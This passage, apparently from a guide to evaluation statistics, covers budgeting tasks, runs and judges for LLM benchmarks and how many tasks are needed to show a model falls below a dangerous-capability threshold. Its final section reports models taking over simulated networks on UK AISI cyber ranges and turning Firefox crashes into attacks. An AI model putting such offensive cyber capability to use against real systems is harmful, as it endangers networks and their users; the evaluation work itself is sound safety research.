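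In his simulations, small samples reliably showed whether to add prompts or repeats when one source of error was clearly larger. When the options were almost equally good, the choice was close to random, but a wrong choice then makes little difference.

Borrowing a pilot from another model is riskier. Messing simulated a strong model with little noise and a cheaper, noisier one. Using the strong model's components for the cheaper one gave projections that were off by 55 to 59%, and the reverse gave errors of 127 to 154%. Yet following the projections led to the wrong first improvement only 9 to 13% of the time, so a borrowed pilot is more useful for choosing what to improve first than for calculating error bars.

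### Projecting designs with real prices

The next step in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter is to find the numbers of tasks and judges that give the highest coefficient for each budget. Suppose the law firm has $20,000. An assignment costs $100 to write and $50 to mark for all six models, and training each lawyer in the marking scheme costs $1,000. The lawyers divide the assignments, so only one lawyer marks each answer.

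| Lawyers | Assignments | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 106 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 53 | 0.90 |

Hiring four lawyers instead of one changes the result a lot, but any number from four to twelve gives nearly the same result. The firm can therefore choose a reasonable number even if its pilot estimates are rough.

### How many runs per task?

Suppose a task costs $c_t$ to build and $c_r$ per run. With a budget of $B$ and $k$ runs per task, the evaluator can afford this many tasks:

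$$n=\frac{B}{c_t+kc_r}$$

The error variance of a model's score on similar tasks is $(\sigma^2_b+\sigma^2_w/k)/n$, where $\sigma^2_b$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma^2_w$ the variance between runs of the same task. Substituting for $n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2_b c_t+\sigma^2_w c_r+k\,\sigma^2_b c_r+\frac{\sigma^2_w c_t}{k}\right)$$

The first two terms don't depend on $k$. The third rises with $k$ and the fourth falls, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of runs is therefore

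$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\times\frac{\sigma^2_w}{\sigma^2_b}}$$

If a task costs $500, a run costs $20 and the two variances are equal, the answer is √25, or five runs. The table shows what $60,000 would buy if both variances were 0.12:

| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 4.6 points |
| 2 | 111 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 85 | 3.9 points |
| 25 | 60 | 4.6 points |

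Any number from two to ten gives a standard error within about 6% of the best.

As tasks become cheaper, the best number of runs per task falls toward one. If ready-made tasks cost nothing, the evaluator should use as many as possible and run each one once. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run per task is worthwhile only when the product under the square root is above 2.

The best number of runs per task also depends on how many models take the same test. With ten models instead of one, each extra run per task costs $200 instead of $20, and the best number falls from five to two. Comparing two similar models takes more runs per task than estimating one model's score. In the earlier example, a single score had a variance of 0.15 between tasks and 0.08 between runs, while the difference between the two models' scores had a variance of only 0.015 between tasks. At the prices above,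 four runs per task are best for estimating one model's score, and twelve runs of each model per task are best for comparing the two.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and estimates its components for computer programming. The study gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so chance differences between runs mattered little. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

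They put the ratio of within-task to between-task variance at 0.28. At that ratio, a second run per task is worthwhile only if a new task costs at least about seven times as much as a run, and five runs are best only if it costs about 88 times as much. If a new task cost a tenth of that, using five runs would make the interval 9% wider than under the best design. If it cost ten times as much as that, the interval would be 1.3% wider.

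Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to estimate the components. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending most of the budget on new problems. They tested at a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would be more valuable with more random sampling.

### When the tasks already exist

Many evaluators use an existing benchmark but don't have the budget to run all of it several times. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers a plan for 880 coding tasks with five runs each, or 4,400 runs. Running every task only once gives no information about how much a task's results would vary between runs. The paper's method uses part of the budget for repeats and, if the evaluator doesn't need to cover every task, skips randomly selected tasks to allow more repeats. The evaluator must choose the tasks and runs before seeing any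 results. The resulting interval is for the score that all 4,400 runs would have given, so it doesn't include uncertainty about new tasks.

An evaluator can run some tasks more often than others. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling, sets the number of runs for each task in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. GPT-5's results varied between runs on only about a third of the METR tasks described earlier, and six runs on each of 100 such tasks gave a standard error of 1.2 points for those 100 tasks. If the evaluator knew which tasks varied and ran the others once each, the same 600 runs would reduce that error to 0.7 points. The error for similar new tasks would hardly change.

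Nobody knows the variances in advance, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out that estimating them uses up the same budget that the allocation is meant to save. With only two pilot runs, a model that solves a task 10% of the time would fail both runs in 81% of cases, and the task would look like a certain failure.

Some comparisons between agents need only a fraction of a benchmark's tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks would usually lead to the same decisions as the full set. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, and for tau-bench 25%, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software problems, even 95% left too many comparisons undecided.

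The share of tasks needed also depends on the size of the difference that matters. On SWE-bench Lite, 35% of the tasks were enough to tell whether one agent led another by at least 10 points. The share for tau-bench rose from 25% to 35%, possibly because more pairs of agents had gaps close to 10 points than close to zero. An evaluator can't carry over a rule such as "use a quarter of the tasks" from one benchmark to another.

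### Two tested budgets

Messing projected the error of 360 designs for the AILuminate safety benchmark. The simplest used 141 answers, one judge and one wording of the judge's instructions, with no repeats.

| Design for 141 answers | Cost | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 judge, 1 run | 1 | – |
| 3 wordings, 3 judges, 1 run | 9 times | 49% |
| 5 wordings, 3 judges, 8 runs | 120 times | only 5% more |

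Nine times as many calls would cut the standard error by 67% only if all the error shrank with the number of calls. The actual reduction is smaller because the answers stay the same and there are still only three judges. Most of the reduction comes from adding judges. A rough calculation from the four largest components suggests that three judges with one wording would cut the standard error by about 40%, using three times the original number of calls.

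Messing could reduce the error in the estimated share of safe answers by 9% without spending more, by using fewer answers and more judges. The best design for a ranking could be different.

Messing compared three ways to spend the same number of calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The first was to ask each question three times, and the second was to ask as many new questions as possible with one wording. The third was to use a pilot of 30 questions to plan the rest, which meant asking all the remaining questions before adding new wordings.

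The second method stopped improving once it had used all 200 questions. The third kept improving as it added wordings, and at large budgets its error was about half that of the second. Wording mattered this much because the target was accuracy on the pool itself. Once every question was in use, the choice of questions no longer added error, and wording accounted for much of what remained. Wording's share of the variance in the G-study, only 2.7%, applies when the questions represent a wider set. If the target had been accuracy on all similar questions, new wordings could not have halved the error, and writing more questions would have helped more.

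### Is the score below the threshold?

A developer may have to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability before releasing it. A model can rank below its rivals and still be dangerous, so this decision depends on the level of its score, and the absolute error applies.

Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a rule that treats a score above 25% as a cause for concern. Treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky would make little sense, because the difference is far smaller than the error. If a model solves 22 of 100 tasks, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 15% to 31%, so the test doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

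The number of tasks needed rises steeply as a model's score approaches the threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is below a 25% threshold takes about 170 independent tasks if the model scores 20%, but about 5,000 if it scores 24%.

The rule must therefore state what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. After considering test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a model. This wording puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, because the company can treat it as dangerous without showing that it has the capability. A small test makes a model harder to clear under such a rule, but easier to clear under a rule that requires proof of danger.

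Even a model that fails every task may have the capability. The $3/n$ rule applies here with successes and failures swapped. If the model's true success rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Tasks, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
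| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Thirty failures in 30 tasks can't exclude a success rate of 9%. If the tasks come from three sources, with ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.2 within a source, they provide about as much information as 11 independent tasks, and the upper bound on the success rate rises to roughly 24%.

Two recent tests of hacking ability show why evaluators should count tasks separately from attempts. The UK AISI tested a new version of Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. It completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

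Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. According to *Section 3*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test had 50 categories of crash and five trials of each. The table shows what either test could exclude if a model failed every attempt:

| Test | Tasks | Attempts | Bound if each attempt were a new task | Bound for similar tasks |
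|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | 2 | 20 | 14% | 78% |
| Anthropic's Firefox test | 50 | 250 | 1.2% | 5.8% |

A claim about other networks or crashes should rest on the last column. Even 5.8% is optimistic for the Firefox test, because all 50 categories come from the part of one browser that runs JavaScript, and some may share an underlying flaw. The test covers only one program, so its sample size for a claim about attacks on other programs is one.

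Mythos Preview completed three attacks on the second cyber range, which proves that it can sometimes take over that network, but its success rate is uncertain (the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%). On the easier range, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The wording of the threshold determines which tasks to fund. One of the two conditions for OpenAI's Critical level is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A test of that condition needs many different systems, and repeated attacks on only two would not be enough.

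Repeated attempts still help reveal rare successes. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A safety team can start with one attempt at each task and add more only if the model fails every task. If any verified success disqualifies the model, the team can stop at the first one.

At $500 each, the 300 tasks needed to exclude a success rate of 1% would cost $150,000 to build. Luettgau and colleagues note that running a single task can cost hundreds of dollars more. A team that can't afford this can also test the steps that an attack requires. If a model consistently fails to find flaws even in simple programs, that is evidence that it can't attack well-defended ones, but the team must first rule out a poor prompt or harness as the cause.
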